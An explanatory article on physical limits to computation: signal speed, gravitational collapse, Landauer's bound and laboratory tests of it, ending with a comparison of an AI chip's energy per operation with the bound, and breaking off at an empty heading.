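# Physical limits on computation: signal speed, black-hole collapse and the energy cost of erasing a bit

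## Three physical limits and what each one caps

Physical limits on computation follow from the laws of nature and apply to every computer, whatever it is made of. Three come up often in discussions of how powerful a machine could become. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so distant parts of a computer have to wait for each other's results. Too much mass in too small a space collapses into a black hole. Erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat. Physicists and computer scientists worked out these limits over the second half of the twentieth century, and writers on artificial intelligence have since asked whether they cap what a machine could do.

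### Bits, gates, entropy and serial depth

A bit is a choice between two values, 0 and 1. Any physical system with two distinguishable states can store one, such as a switch, a small magnet or an electric charge that sits on one side or the other. In *Information Is Physical* (1991), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer described a computer as an array of bits plus machinery that turns one pattern of bits into another. That machinery consists of logic gates, which take in one or more bits and output a result. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1.

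An operation is reversible if its input can always be recovered from its output, as with NOT. AND is irreversible because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. ERASE is also irreversible, since it sets a bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value. Reversible computing uses only reversible operations, so the machine need not erase any bits.

Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joule per kelvin. Dividing S by k ln 2 converts it to bits. Ten switches in unknown positions could form any of 1,024 patterns, which is 10 bits. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd used this conversion to estimate how much memory a given amount of matter could provide.

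Computers also differ in how much work they do at once. To sum 1,024 numbers, a machine with a single adder performs 1,023 additions in a row. A machine with 512 adders can sum the numbers in pairs, then sum the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. It still performs 1,023 additions, but most of them run in parallel. This method has a serial depth of 10, which is the number of steps that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. More two-input adders would not reduce it. Some computations can hardly be run in parallel at all. For example, a weather simulation that advances hour by hour cannot begin Tuesday until it has finished Monday.

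### Signal speed caps successive steps per second

Take a machine of width D whose signals travel at speed v. If each step needs a result from the far side, then in time T the machine can complete at most

T·v/D steps.

A signal travelling at speed v takes a time D/v, called the crossing time, to cross a computer of width D. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a computer 30 centimetres wide can complete at most a billion steps per second if each step requires a signal to cross it. A computer ten times as wide can complete at most a hundred million. If each step also requires a reply from the far side, the signal crosses twice and the maximum rate halves.

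The formula does not include the number of gates or their speed. The limit applies to successive steps that depend on distant results, not to the total amount of work. A machine with a trillion gates can perform far more than a billion operations per second if most gates use only results from neighbouring gates.

Chip designers already work close to this limit. The computer engineer Igor Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, pointed out that each clock cycle of a 5-gigahertz processor lasts 200 trillionths of a second, in which even light travels only about 6 centimetres, not much more than the width of a chip. Signals in real wires are slower than light, and far too slow to cross the whole chip in one cycle.

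Distance also limits how much parallel processing can speed up a computation, and Markov regards a 1988 theorem by Fisher on this point as one of the few reasonably tight limits in the field. If the best method on a single processor takes n steps, an unlimited number of processors filling three-dimensional space still needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of n. Within t steps, a result can draw only on processors within a distance proportional to t. The number of these processors grows as t³ and each has done at most t steps, so the work that can feed into the result grows as t⁴. On a flat chip, the bound is the cube root of n. Leaving constant factors aside, a job of a trillion steps would still take at least about 1,000 steps in three dimensions and 10,000 on a flat chip. Abstract models of parallel computing predict much larger gains for tasks such as multiplying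 matrices, but they ignore the effect of distance on communication.

### Gravity caps mass and memory in a given space

A mass M that lies entirely within the radius

2GM/c²

is a black hole. Here G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light, and the radius is the Schwarzschild radius of that mass. For one kilogram Lloyd gives 1.485 × 10^-27 metre, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. For the mass of the Earth the same formula gives about 9 millimetres.

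The formula also limits how much mass fits into a given space. A sphere of one-metre radius could hold at most 6.7 × 10^26 kilograms, or a little over a hundred Earths. Memory is limited too, because storing bits takes matter or energy that can be in many different states. The Bekenstein bound gives the most information that a region of given radius and energy can hold, and a black hole reaches that maximum.

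No computer on a desk or in a data centre is anywhere near collapsing into a black hole, but a large enough ball of matter at any fixed density would lie inside its own Schwarzschild radius. That radius grows in direct proportion to mass, whereas a ball with eight times the mass at the same density is only twice as wide. Packing a machine more tightly shortens signal delays and so allows more successive steps per second, but a given mass can shrink only so far before it collapses.

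### Heat caps erasures per joule

Erasing one random bit at temperature T releases on average at least

kT ln 2

of heat. This is Landauer's bound. T now stands for temperature in kelvin, and at 300 kelvin, a warm room, the bound is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joule. One joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. At room temperature it pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, and at half that temperature for twice as many.

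*Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (Landauer, 1961) uses the second law of thermodynamics to derive the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. It applies this bound to any device whose output does not uniquely determine its inputs, including AND as well as ERASE. An AND gate with two random inputs outputs 0 three times in four, so its output carries only about 0.81 bit of the original 2 bits. If the machine keeps no other record of the inputs, it loses about 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joule as heat at 300 K.

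Landauer's bound applies to erasing random bits. He noted that if a designer knows every bit in a row is already 1, resetting the row to 1 takes no action and requires no energy. The bound also doesn't apply to reversible steps. It therefore limits erasures per joule, and limits operations per joule only for a machine that discards information as it computes. Ordinary computers discard information at almost every step, but they release so much more heat for other reasons that Landauer called the minimum negligible for the components of his day.

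### How the limits came to light

The first estimate of the heat produced by computing was too pessimistic. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, traced it to a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, printed in 1966, that assigned an energy loss of kT ln 2 to every "elementary act of information". Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, was warier of the attribution because it rests on an edition that Arthur Burks published nine years after von Neumann's death. Landauer's 1961 paper tied the loss to discarding information rather than to computing in general, but he still believed that a useful computer had to discard information. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that it did not, and Landauer recalled needing some months to accept the idea. The modern statement of the principle, as in Bennett (2002), *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible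 Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, covers merging two computation paths as well as erasing a bit. Meanwhile, others had studied the limits that energy and gravity place on computation. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann derived a maximum computing speed from a system's energy, though Lloyd reports that later critics objected to his interpretation of the uncertainty principle. Jacob Bekenstein published his bound on information in 1981. In 2000 Lloyd combined these lines of work to calculate the greatest speed and memory that physics would allow a one-kilogram computer.

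### Laws of nature and engineering limits

A limit set by natural law applies to every possible device, while an engineering limit applies to a particular material, design or budget, and a better design may remove it. The two are easy to confuse because both can seem impossible to overcome to the people working near them.

In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because the chip would have needed awkward cooling. Markov notes that chips of one later generation reached 3 to 4 gigahertz, although the industry had once forecast 10. The obstacle was heat in one kind of transistor circuit, not a constant of nature, and manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power that the industry kept up for decades, is also not a law of nature but what Lloyd calls "a law of human ingenuity".

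Some apparent physical limits are really engineering limits. Light blurs when a lens focuses it to a very small spot, and by the standard formula, lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not have been able to print details much smaller than 70 nanometres. Chipmakers nevertheless used them for chip generations labelled 45, 22 and eventually 14 nanometres. The diffraction formula was correct, but engineers had dropped the assumption that the stencil must look like the pattern it prints. They distorted the stencil in advance so that the blurred image came out right. Markov concludes that the way around a limit usually starts from its assumptions.

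The three physical limits have assumptions too. The constants c, G and k are fixed, but a programmer can rearrange a computation so that fewer steps need results from the far side of the machine. A designer can spread mass over a larger volume, or use reversible steps and erase less. Some quantities in the formulas also depend partly on engineering. The signal speed v depends on the wire or fibre, though it cannot exceed c, and the temperature T depends on the cooling.

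These limits are also far off. In 2014 Markov cited two estimates from fundamental physics of how long Moore's law could last, one of 150 more years and one of 600, while the semiconductor industry forecast 10 to 20. He judged the physical estimates too loose to constrain practical computers. Computers could stop improving because of cost or manufacturing long before they approached the physical limits.

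### Why none of them measures intelligence

The three limits cap steps per second, kilograms per sphere and erasures per joule, but how many problems a computer can solve within them also depends on its method and hardware design. Finding a name in an unsorted list of a million entries can take a million comparisons, while the same computer needs only about 20 if the list is sorted. Markov cites special-purpose circuits that decode video 500 times more efficiently than general-purpose ones.

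For some problems, more computation brings no benefit. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that intelligence has no standalone measure and shows only in the problems it can solve. His example is checkers. Researchers have solved the game, so a program that already plays it perfectly gains nothing from a faster machine. Some other problems cannot be solved at any speed. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually halt.

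Yampolskiy holds that hardware limits bind all software, but that obstacles in the software itself may be larger for a system that tries to improve its own intelligence. A machine with a finite number of steps can solve only so many problems, so its ability has a ceiling. The height of that ceiling depends on how quickly problem-solving ability grows with computation. No law of physics determines that rate, so researchers have to estimate it from algorithms and the performance of actual systems, and they disagree about the answer.

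## Erasing one bit in the laboratory

Landauer proposed his bound in 1961, but no one tested it for about fifty years. At room temperature, the heat involved is a little under half the average kinetic energy of one air molecule, far too little for a thermometer to register. Experimenters eventually tracked a single microscopic object closely enough to calculate the heat from its path.

### From half the states to kT ln 2

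Suppose a bit consists of one particle in a box with a partition down the middle. The left half stands for 0, the right half for 1, and the surroundings are at temperature T. If each half offers the particle W microscopic states and both halves are equally likely, the particle could be in any of 2W states, so its entropy is k ln 2W. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left half wherever it started. It then has only W states open to it and an entropy of k ln W. The entropy of the bit has fallen by

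k ln 2W − k ln W = k ln 2.

W drops out, so the size of the box and the kind of particle make no difference.

By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the bit and its surroundings together cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The argument assumes that both values were equally likely, that the surroundings are in equilibrium at a single temperature, and that the erasure always works. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, also give the minimum for a procedure that succeeds only with probability p:

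kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The minimum heat released by erasing a bit falls quickly as the error rate rises. It is 0.69 kT for perfect erasure, 0.49 kT for 95% success and 0.19 kT for 80% success. An unreliable erasure can therefore release less than kT ln 2 without violating any physical law, and experimenters have to correct for this.

### Szilard's engine and the demon's memory

A thought experiment reaches the same number from another direction. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that watches the molecules of a gas and works a small door so that fast ones collect on one side and slow ones on the other. The resulting temperature difference could drive an engine, although the demon had done no work, and the second law forbids that. Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle in 1929 to one molecule in a box of volume V. The demon slides a partition into the middle, looks to see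 which half holds the molecule, and puts a piston on the empty side. The molecule pushes the piston back until it has the whole box again. A single molecule exerts a pressure kT/v in a volume v, so as v grows from V/2 to V it does work

∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2.

The surroundings supply this energy as heat, and the demon can start again.

In *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) recount how physicists tried to find the step at which the demon must dissipate energy. Léon Brillouin argued that it was the observation. Bennett showed in 1982 that a demon can in principle observe and record the result with no minimum dissipation, and Oliver Penrose had independently reached a similar conclusion. But after one cycle the demon's memory holds a random bit, left or right, which it has to erase to return to its initial state. If the erasure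 releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, it uses up all the work that the molecule delivered. If it released any less, the demon could run an engine forever on heat from a single source.

Running Szilard's engine backwards erases a bit. The operator removes the partition, which lets the molecule move through the whole box, and then slowly pushes the molecule into the left half with a piston. The push takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which passes to the surroundings as heat. An ideal, very slow process can therefore reach the bound.

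### Erasure in a double well

In the laboratory, an energy landscape with two valleys, called a double well, takes the place of the box. A particle in the left valley stands for 0 and one in the right valley for 1. The surrounding water or air constantly jostles the particle, with a typical energy of about kT. If the hill between the valleys is many times kT high, the particle almost never gets over it, and the bit is stable. Erasure takes four steps.

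1. Lower the barrier. The jostling now carries the particle back and forth between the valleys, so its position no longer depends on where it started. The bit was random anyway, so its entropy has not changed, and a slow enough lowering costs nothing on average.
2. Tilt the landscape towards the chosen valley. The particle spends more and more of its time there, until it is there almost always. The tilt works like the piston, squeezing the particle from two valleys into one, and this is the step that takes at least kT ln 2 of work.
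3. Raise the barrier while the tilt still holds the particle in place.
4. Remove the tilt. The landscape is as it was at the start, but the particle is now in the chosen valley.

The particle has the same average energy at the end as at the start, so all the work done on it has gone into the surroundings as heat. The operator applies the same four steps whatever the bit's value. An operator who measured the bit first could leave the particle alone half the time, but would then have to erase the record of the measurement.

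### The first test, with a bead in a laser trap

A team including Antoine Bérut and Sergio Ciliberto in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and the 2015 paper describes the experiment in full. The bit was a glass bead two micrometres across, in water at room temperature. A laser beam jumped between two spots about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, which was fast enough to act on the bead as two steady valleys. At high laser power the barrier between them was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have stayed in one valley for about 3,000 seconds on average. Dimming the laser over one second cut the barrier to 2.2 kT and the average stay to about 10 seconds. The team then moved the water cell sideways at a steadily increasing speed. The moving water dragged the bead towards the chosen valley with a force of a few hundredths of a trillionth of a newton, which served as the tilt.

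A camera recorded the bead's position 502 times a second. The drag force was known, so force times distance, added up along the path, gave the heat. The team repeated each setting a few hundred times and varied the duration of the push, τ, from 5 to 40 seconds. In units of kT, the average heat for the best-tuned runs followed

ln 2 + 8.15/τ,

with τ in seconds. On this curve a 10-second push costs about 1.5 kT and a 40-second push about 0.9 kT. When the team let the fit choose its own value for an infinitely slow erasure, it gave 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.69.

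The agreement is good, though the test had gaps. The team removed the tilt before raising the barrier, the reverse of the ideal order, so in roughly 5% of runs the bead slipped back during the last second. The quoted averages cover only the runs that ended in the right valley. The team did not measure the heat from dimming and brightening the laser, but simulations put it at about a tenth of the bound. One series, with a 40-second push and too weak a force, appeared to beat the bound because its successful runs released only 0.59 kT on average. But one run in five had failed. The average over all runs in that series was 0.26 kT, which is above the 0.19 kT minimum for an 80% success rate.

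### A feedback trap and a control experiment

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) closed most of these gaps in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. They followed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide in water. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer located the particle in a camera image, calculated the force a double well would exert at that point, and applied it through electrodes. The particle moved as if it were in a physical double well, and the team could give this virtual well any shape. They set the barrier at 13 kT, high enough that the particle never hopped over by chance during a cycle, and performed the four steps in the ideal order. Every particle ended in the chosen well.

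The team collected about an hour of cycles at each speed and extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure. The work came to 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, which agrees with kT ln 2 (about 0.69 kT).

They also ran the same sequence without the tilt. The barrier went down and up, and the particle finished in either well with equal probability, so two states were possible both before and after. The extrapolated work for this control was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Handling the particle in much the same way took almost no work when the number of possible states stayed the same, so the work of full erasure came from reducing two states to one. The result also supports the idea of moving bits around without erasing them.

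In both experiments, some single runs released less heat than the bound, and a few even drew heat from the water, because random thermal motion had pushed the particle in the right direction. The bound applies only to the average heat released over many erasures.

### Magnets, a superconducting circuit and a single atom

In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014), a preprint of work published in 2016, Hong, Lambson and colleagues tested the kind of element that stores data on a hard disk, which is a better computer part than a bead in water. Each bit was a flake of nickel-iron less than 100 nanometres across, small enough for its more than 10,000 atomic magnets to point the same way, either up or down. A magnetic field across the flake removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second field along it pushed the magnetisation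 to the chosen one. The team plotted magnetisation against field and found the energy loss by comparing the areas of the resulting loops. They used a laser spot that covered about 10,000 flakes at once, and a full sweep of the field took 20 minutes.

At 300 K the average loss per bit was (6.09 ± 1.43) × 10^-21 joule, about twice the bound. A second set of runs, at temperatures from 300 to 400 K, gave (4.2 ± 0.9) × 10^-21 joule. The preprint describes the results as consistent with the bound within two standard deviations, which is true of the second set, but the first lies slightly further out. The team attributed most of the excess to flakes misaligned with the field by about one degree. These figures are much less precise than those from the feedback trap, but they show that a practical kind of memory can come within a small factor of the bound. They exclude the energy used to produce the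 magnetic fields.

Saira, Matheny and colleagues (*Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of erasure with superconducting flux logic*, 2020) erased bits stored as magnetic flux in a superconducting circuit at 0.5 K. They recorded 100,000 erasures for each procedure, and the spread of work values matched the theory. The experiment extended the test to an electronic circuit, but it did not clearly probe quantum behaviour because thermal fluctuations drove the circuit from one state to the other.

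In 2018, Yan and colleagues erased a bit stored in two internal states of a single ultracold trapped ion. The ion's vibration in the trap served as the surroundings. Such small surroundings change noticeably when they absorb heat, so the team tested an exact equation that links the energy cost of erasure to the entropy changes of the bit and its surroundings, rather than whether the cost approached kT ln 2. The equation held. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) counts the result as a demonstration of the principle at the level of one atom, and *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020) lists the experiment among the recent tests of erasure.

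Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues (2026) proved in *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* that the ideal minimum energy needed to erase a bit is the same for quantum and ordinary bits. With limited time and equipment, however, a quantum bit needs more precise control, longer operation and larger energy gaps to reach the same reliability. An ordinary bit spreads its value over a great many particles, which can all be cooled at once, and the majority still gives the right value if a few go wrong. The calculation is theoretical and concerns one family of cooling procedures.

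### Why fast erasure costs more

All the slow experiments show the same pattern, an excess over the bound that halves when the duration doubles. For a particle in water the cause is friction. To cover a distance d in time τ, the particle moves at speed d/τ. The drag is proportional to speed, so it is γd/τ for some constant γ, and working against it over the distance d takes

γd²/τ.

The constant γ equals kT/D, where D measures how quickly the particle diffuses, so the excess can also be written as kT × d²/(Dτ). The quantity d²/D is roughly the time the particle would take to diffuse from one valley to the other on its own. In the feedback trap the valleys were 5 micrometres apart and this time was about 15 seconds. Jun and colleagues measured an excess of 1.39 kT for a cycle of that length, and a tenth as much for a cycle ten times as long.

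These tests are therefore slow largely because the apparatus is large. A particle that diffused at the same rate between valleys 5 nanometres apart would need a millionth of the time for the same excess, or about 15 microseconds.

The exact price depends on how the operator moves the landscape. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, and in a companion paper, *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (2020), calculated the least work for a given duration when the operator can reshape the landscape freely. If the particle has to finish in equilibrium within its valley, the minimum is

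kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

where B is close to the diffusion time. If the particle may finish in the right valley but still out of equilibrium, B can be up to four times smaller for short durations.

Friction may not be the only limit on how fast a bit can be erased. In *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022) modelled a bit as the presence or absence of a single electron-like particle that can interact strongly with its surroundings. Their result suggests that erasure takes at least ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or about 25 millionths of a billionth of a second at room temperature.

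Friction can also be made small enough that a memory is underdamped, meaning it swings several times or more before coming to rest. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny springy beam that vibrates 1,090 times a second in air, with a feedback loop to supply the two valleys. For slow erasures the excess again fell as one over the duration, with B at about 4 milliseconds. B was 8 seconds for the bead in the laser trap, so the beam reaches the same excess about two thousand times faster.

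The pattern changes for erasures shorter than about 2 milliseconds, the time the beam takes to exchange heat with the air. The beam then has too little time to shed heat while the operator squeezes it into one valley, so its temperature doubles, much as air heats up in a bicycle pump. The minimum work for the squeeze rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, and moving the beam takes additional work. With a simple linear procedure, the hot beam often ended in the wrong valley. The team used a neural network to search for better procedures by trial and selection in simulation, then ran them on the real beam. These procedures failed between about 0.1% and 1% of the time, and the work they required rose much more slowly with speed than an extension of the slow-erasure curve would predict. The energy left in the beam still passes to the air afterwards.

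### The superconducting vortex bit

In October 2026 Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) reported a memory element that works far faster than a bead and at much lower energy, though they did not erase a bit with it. The element is a superconducting vortex, an electric current circulating around a thread of magnetic field. The team cooled a strip of niobium 55 nanometres thick to 4.2 K, where the bound is 4.0 × 10^-23 joule. Defects in the metal hold a vortex in place, and two neighbouring defects form a double well. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor 300 nanometres above the strip tracked it to within about a third of a nanometre. The team calculated the work from the lag between the push and the motion.

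For one pair of defects, the measured work per cycle was as low as four times the bound, or about 1.6 × 10^-22 joule. The current followed a steady sine wave, so each cycle moved the vortex across and back from a known position, making two crossings. An erasure starts from a random position and moves the vortex at most once, so it makes half a crossing on average. When chance hops play no role, a full cycle should therefore take four times as much work as an erasure in the same landscape.

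The figure for erasure comes from a computer simulation fitted to these measurements. The team started the simulated vortex at random in either well, tilted the landscape fully once, and averaged 1,000 repetitions. They concluded that a working memory bit would need about five times the bound at 150,000 operations a second, and estimated that it would need about ten times the bound at 250 million, a rate well beyond their equipment.

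At low frequencies, some of the measured work fell below kT ln 2. This did not violate Landauer's limit, because in those landscapes the vortex hopped between the wells by itself several thousand times a second and so could not store a bit for the length of a slow cycle. Entropy passed from the vortex to its surroundings each time the landscape tilted, then returned when the landscape levelled out and the vortex's position had time to become random again.

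### What refrigeration does to the bound

The vortex bit appears to gain a great deal from the cold, since the bound at 4.2 K is 71 times lower than at 300 K. But a machine in a warm room has to be kept cold, and the refrigerator uses energy too. An ideal refrigerator creates no entropy. If it takes heat Q from a cold chamber at temperature C and releases heat R into a room at temperature H, then R/H = Q/C, so R = Q × H/C. An ideal erasure in the chamber releases kC ln 2, and the room therefore receives

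kC ln 2 × H/C = kH ln 2.

The chamber's temperature cancels out, so the heat that ends up in the room is exactly what an ideal erasure at room temperature would have released.

The same multiplication applies to a bit that takes more than the minimum energy to erase. Five times the bound at 4.2 K is 2.0 × 10^-22 joule. Including the energy used by a perfect refrigerator, the total is 1.4 × 10^-20 joule, five times the bound at 300 K. Real refrigerators use more energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that cooling considerably shrinks the million-fold advantage claimed for the vortex bit over today's chips. Cold hardware can still be worth having if it wastes less energy in other ways, as superconductors do. To lower the bound itself, a computer needs cold surroundings into which it can release its heat.

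### Is the proof circular?

Jun and colleagues noted in 2014 that the arguments for the principle had persuaded most physicists but that some authors remained sceptical. The best-known objection, made by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton in 1999, is a dilemma about Maxwell's demon. If the demon obeys the second law like any other physical system, its failure follows at once and talk of information adds nothing. If the second law might not apply to the demon, nobody may use that law to derive the cost of erasing its memory. On this view, defenders of the principle derive the bound from the second law and then use it to defend the same law.

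Bennett conceded much of this in his 2002 notes on the principle. He agreed that it is in a sense a consequence or restatement of the second law, but argued that it still explains something because it shows which step of the demon's work must dissipate energy, which Brillouin had got wrong even though he accepted the second law.

Another reply starts from mechanics and does not assume the second law. Suppose that the surroundings could initially be in any of N states, whichever value the bit has, so that bit and surroundings together have 2N possible states. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one, so 2N states remain possible after the erasure. The bit is now 0 in all of them, so the surroundings must have 2N possible states instead of N, and their entropy has risen by k ln 2. The argument assumes that the surroundings began in a random state independent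 of the bit, and it needs thermal equilibrium to convert the rise in entropy into an amount of heat. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* presents such statistical reasoning as so well confirmed that the principle follows rigorously. A sceptic can still ask what justifies the statistical assumptions, but the same question applies to most of thermodynamics.

The charge of circularity matters less for a limit on computers than for the demon. An engineer who accepts the second law can derive the bound from it without using the bound to defend the law. Earman and Norton's objection weakens the principle as an explanation, but gives no reason to expect a machine that erases random bits with less energy than the bound requires.

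Norton raised a more practical difficulty in 2013. He argued that at the scale of molecules, thermal fluctuations disturb the pistons and partitions as well as the particle, and suppressing them takes far more energy than kT ln 2. The experiments do not settle this, because they measured only the work done on the bit and left out the energy used by the apparatus. In the laser trap, the beam alone carried about 0.15 joule during a ten-second push, some 5 × 10^19 times the bound. If Norton is right, kT ln 2 per erasure is still a valid lower bound, but no complete machine can get close to it.

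### An erasure below the bound

*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, February 2026) reported erasures 22% below the bound. The bit was another springy beam in air at room temperature, and electronics pulled it towards one of two rest positions, depending on which side of the midpoint it was. When the electronics switched the pull just as the beam crossed the midpoint, slow erasures took kT ln 2 of energy, as expected. Dago and Bellon then delayed the switch, so the beam had to overshoot slightly. The overshoot turned some of the beam's kinetic energy into potential energy, which the delayed switch then removed, so each crossing cooled the beam a little. Over a two-second erasure the work averaged 0.53 kT and the heat 0.54 kT, where T is the temperature of the room. Both agreed with a model in which the beam behaves as if its surroundings were at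 78% of room temperature. When the electronics switched early instead, the beam warmed up and erasure took more energy than the bound.

Dago and Bellon describe the late switch as a Maxwell's demon built into the feedback loop, and they do not claim to have broken Landauer's principle. To time the switch, the electronics must store which side the beam came from, and the measured work does not account for this information about the bit. Dago and Bellon did not measure the energy the electronics used for this memory, so the missing energy is an inference from the second law. In the extreme case of a very long delay, the beam never leaves its first valley while the two rest positions move together, and the work done on it is zero. The electronics still hold a record of which valley that was. They lose this one-bit record when the two valleys merge, and erasing it takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

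## An AI chip compared with Landauer's bound

The slowest laboratory erasures come close to Landauer's bound, but they handle one bit at a time and take seconds or minutes. An AI chip performs quadrillions of operations per second, and each operation releases about as much heat as erasing a hundred million bits at Landauer's bound. Part of this gap is because a single arithmetic operation uses hundreds of logic gates. Most of the rest comes from charging and discharging transistors and wires each time they switch.

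### FLOP per joule

AI programs consist mostly of multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers. Engineers count these in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A floating-point number has a few significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and its precision is the number of bits it occupies. AI chips often use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, because neural networks still work well with coarse rounding.

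For Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 graphics processor (GPU) with 208 billion transistors, NVIDIA specifies 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision and a maximum power of 1,400 watts. A watt is one joule per second, so the chip performs

5 × 10^15 / 1,400 = 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

Each operation takes 2.8 × 10^-13 joule, about 98 million times kT ln 2 at 300 K. The same chip reaches 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers. These are peak rates, which real programs seldom sustain.

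### From erasures to arithmetic

Landauer's bound limits erasures, so a comparison with FLOP per joule needs a number of erasures per FLOP. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, reasoned that an operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits. They allowed a little more for intermediate results and rounded the total to 10. With 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule at room temperature, this gives

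3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

By one estimate, current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude short of the limit set by Landauer's bound. Blackwell Ultra reaches that efficiency only with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, it falls 6.9 orders of magnitude short.

Ten erasures per FLOP is too low for ordinary circuits. A multiplier is a network of gates, and each gate overwrites its previous output when new numbers arrive. The chip does not first use the old inputs to undo that output, so each overwrite is an erasure. A circuit that lost only 10 bits per FLOP would have to clear nearly all its intermediate results reversibly.

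The simplest multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, describe a 4-bit version with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. The same layout for 8 bits needs 64 AND gates to multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, then 48 full adders and 8 half adders to sum the rows. A full adder adds three bits and takes five gates, while a half adder adds two bits and takes two gates. The multiplier therefore has

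64 + 48 × 5 + 8 × 2 = 320 gates.

AI chips usually add each product to a running total. If the total is 32 bits wide, this takes another 32 full adders, or 160 gates, which brings the gate count to 480. Chipmakers count a multiply-and-add as two FLOP, so each FLOP takes about 240 erasures. The bound becomes 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, and the gap for Blackwell Ultra shrinks from 6.9 to 5.5 orders of magnitude.

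This count is approximate. It treats every output as a random bit, although an AND gate outputs 0 most of the time, so erasing its output loses less information. It also assumes whole-number arithmetic, whereas 8-bit floating-point arithmetic needs a smaller multiplier but extra gates to add exponents and line up digits. Control circuits add more gates. Ho and colleagues estimated that NVIDIA's older H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors for a 16-bit operation as the multiplier itself requires. A similar overhead here would reduce the gap to 4.5 orders of magnitude.

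Reversible steps would raise the ceiling on FLOP per joule. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers takes two billion FLOP, but at 8 bits per number the inputs contain only 16 million bits. A machine that computed the product reversibly and then erased only the inputs would erase less than a hundredth of a bit per FLOP.

### Charging transistors and wires

A transistor is a switch that opens or closes depending on the charge on its control electrode. Nearly all processors use CMOS circuits, in which one group of transistors connects an output wire to the supply voltage V to write a 1, and another group connects it to ground to write a 0. The wire and the electrodes it leads to have a capacitance C, which is the charge they hold per volt.

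To write a 1, the supply pushes a charge CV onto the wire and delivers energy CV². Half of this turns into heat on the way, however small the resistance, and the other half stays on the wire. Writing a 0 drains the wire to the ground and turns the stored half into heat as well. Each switch therefore releases

½CV².

Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-10 farad per metre, and Ho and colleagues estimate that a modern chip has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. At a typical 0.7 volt, charging that much wire takes 1.2 × 10^-17 joule, about 4,100 times Landauer's bound. Charging a one-centimetre wire takes 4.9 × 10^-13 joule, close to the 6 × 10^-13 joule they list for sending a bit across a chip.

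Wires have come to account for a larger share of a chip's switching energy as transistors have shrunk. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a wire's capacitance per unit length has barely changed, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. In 2004 Magen and colleagues attributed about half of a processor's switching energy to its wires. Ho and colleagues think it likely that wires now account for most of it.

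Fetching data from farther away takes even more energy. A large neural network does not fit into the small memories next to the arithmetic circuits, so the chip keeps most of it in separate memory chips. Ho and colleagues put the energy for reading one bit from such memory at about 5 × 10^-12 joule, or 1.7 billion times the bound. At that rate, fetching an 8-bit number takes as much energy as 140 operations on Blackwell Ultra.

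Blackwell Ultra can read 8 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory, so it reaches its peak rate only if each 8-bit number it reads is used in 625 operations on average. At the same energy per bit, reading at full speed would take 320 watts, almost a quarter of the chip's power. Programmers therefore arrange calculations to reuse each number as often as possible before fetching another.

### Leakage, voltage and thermal errors

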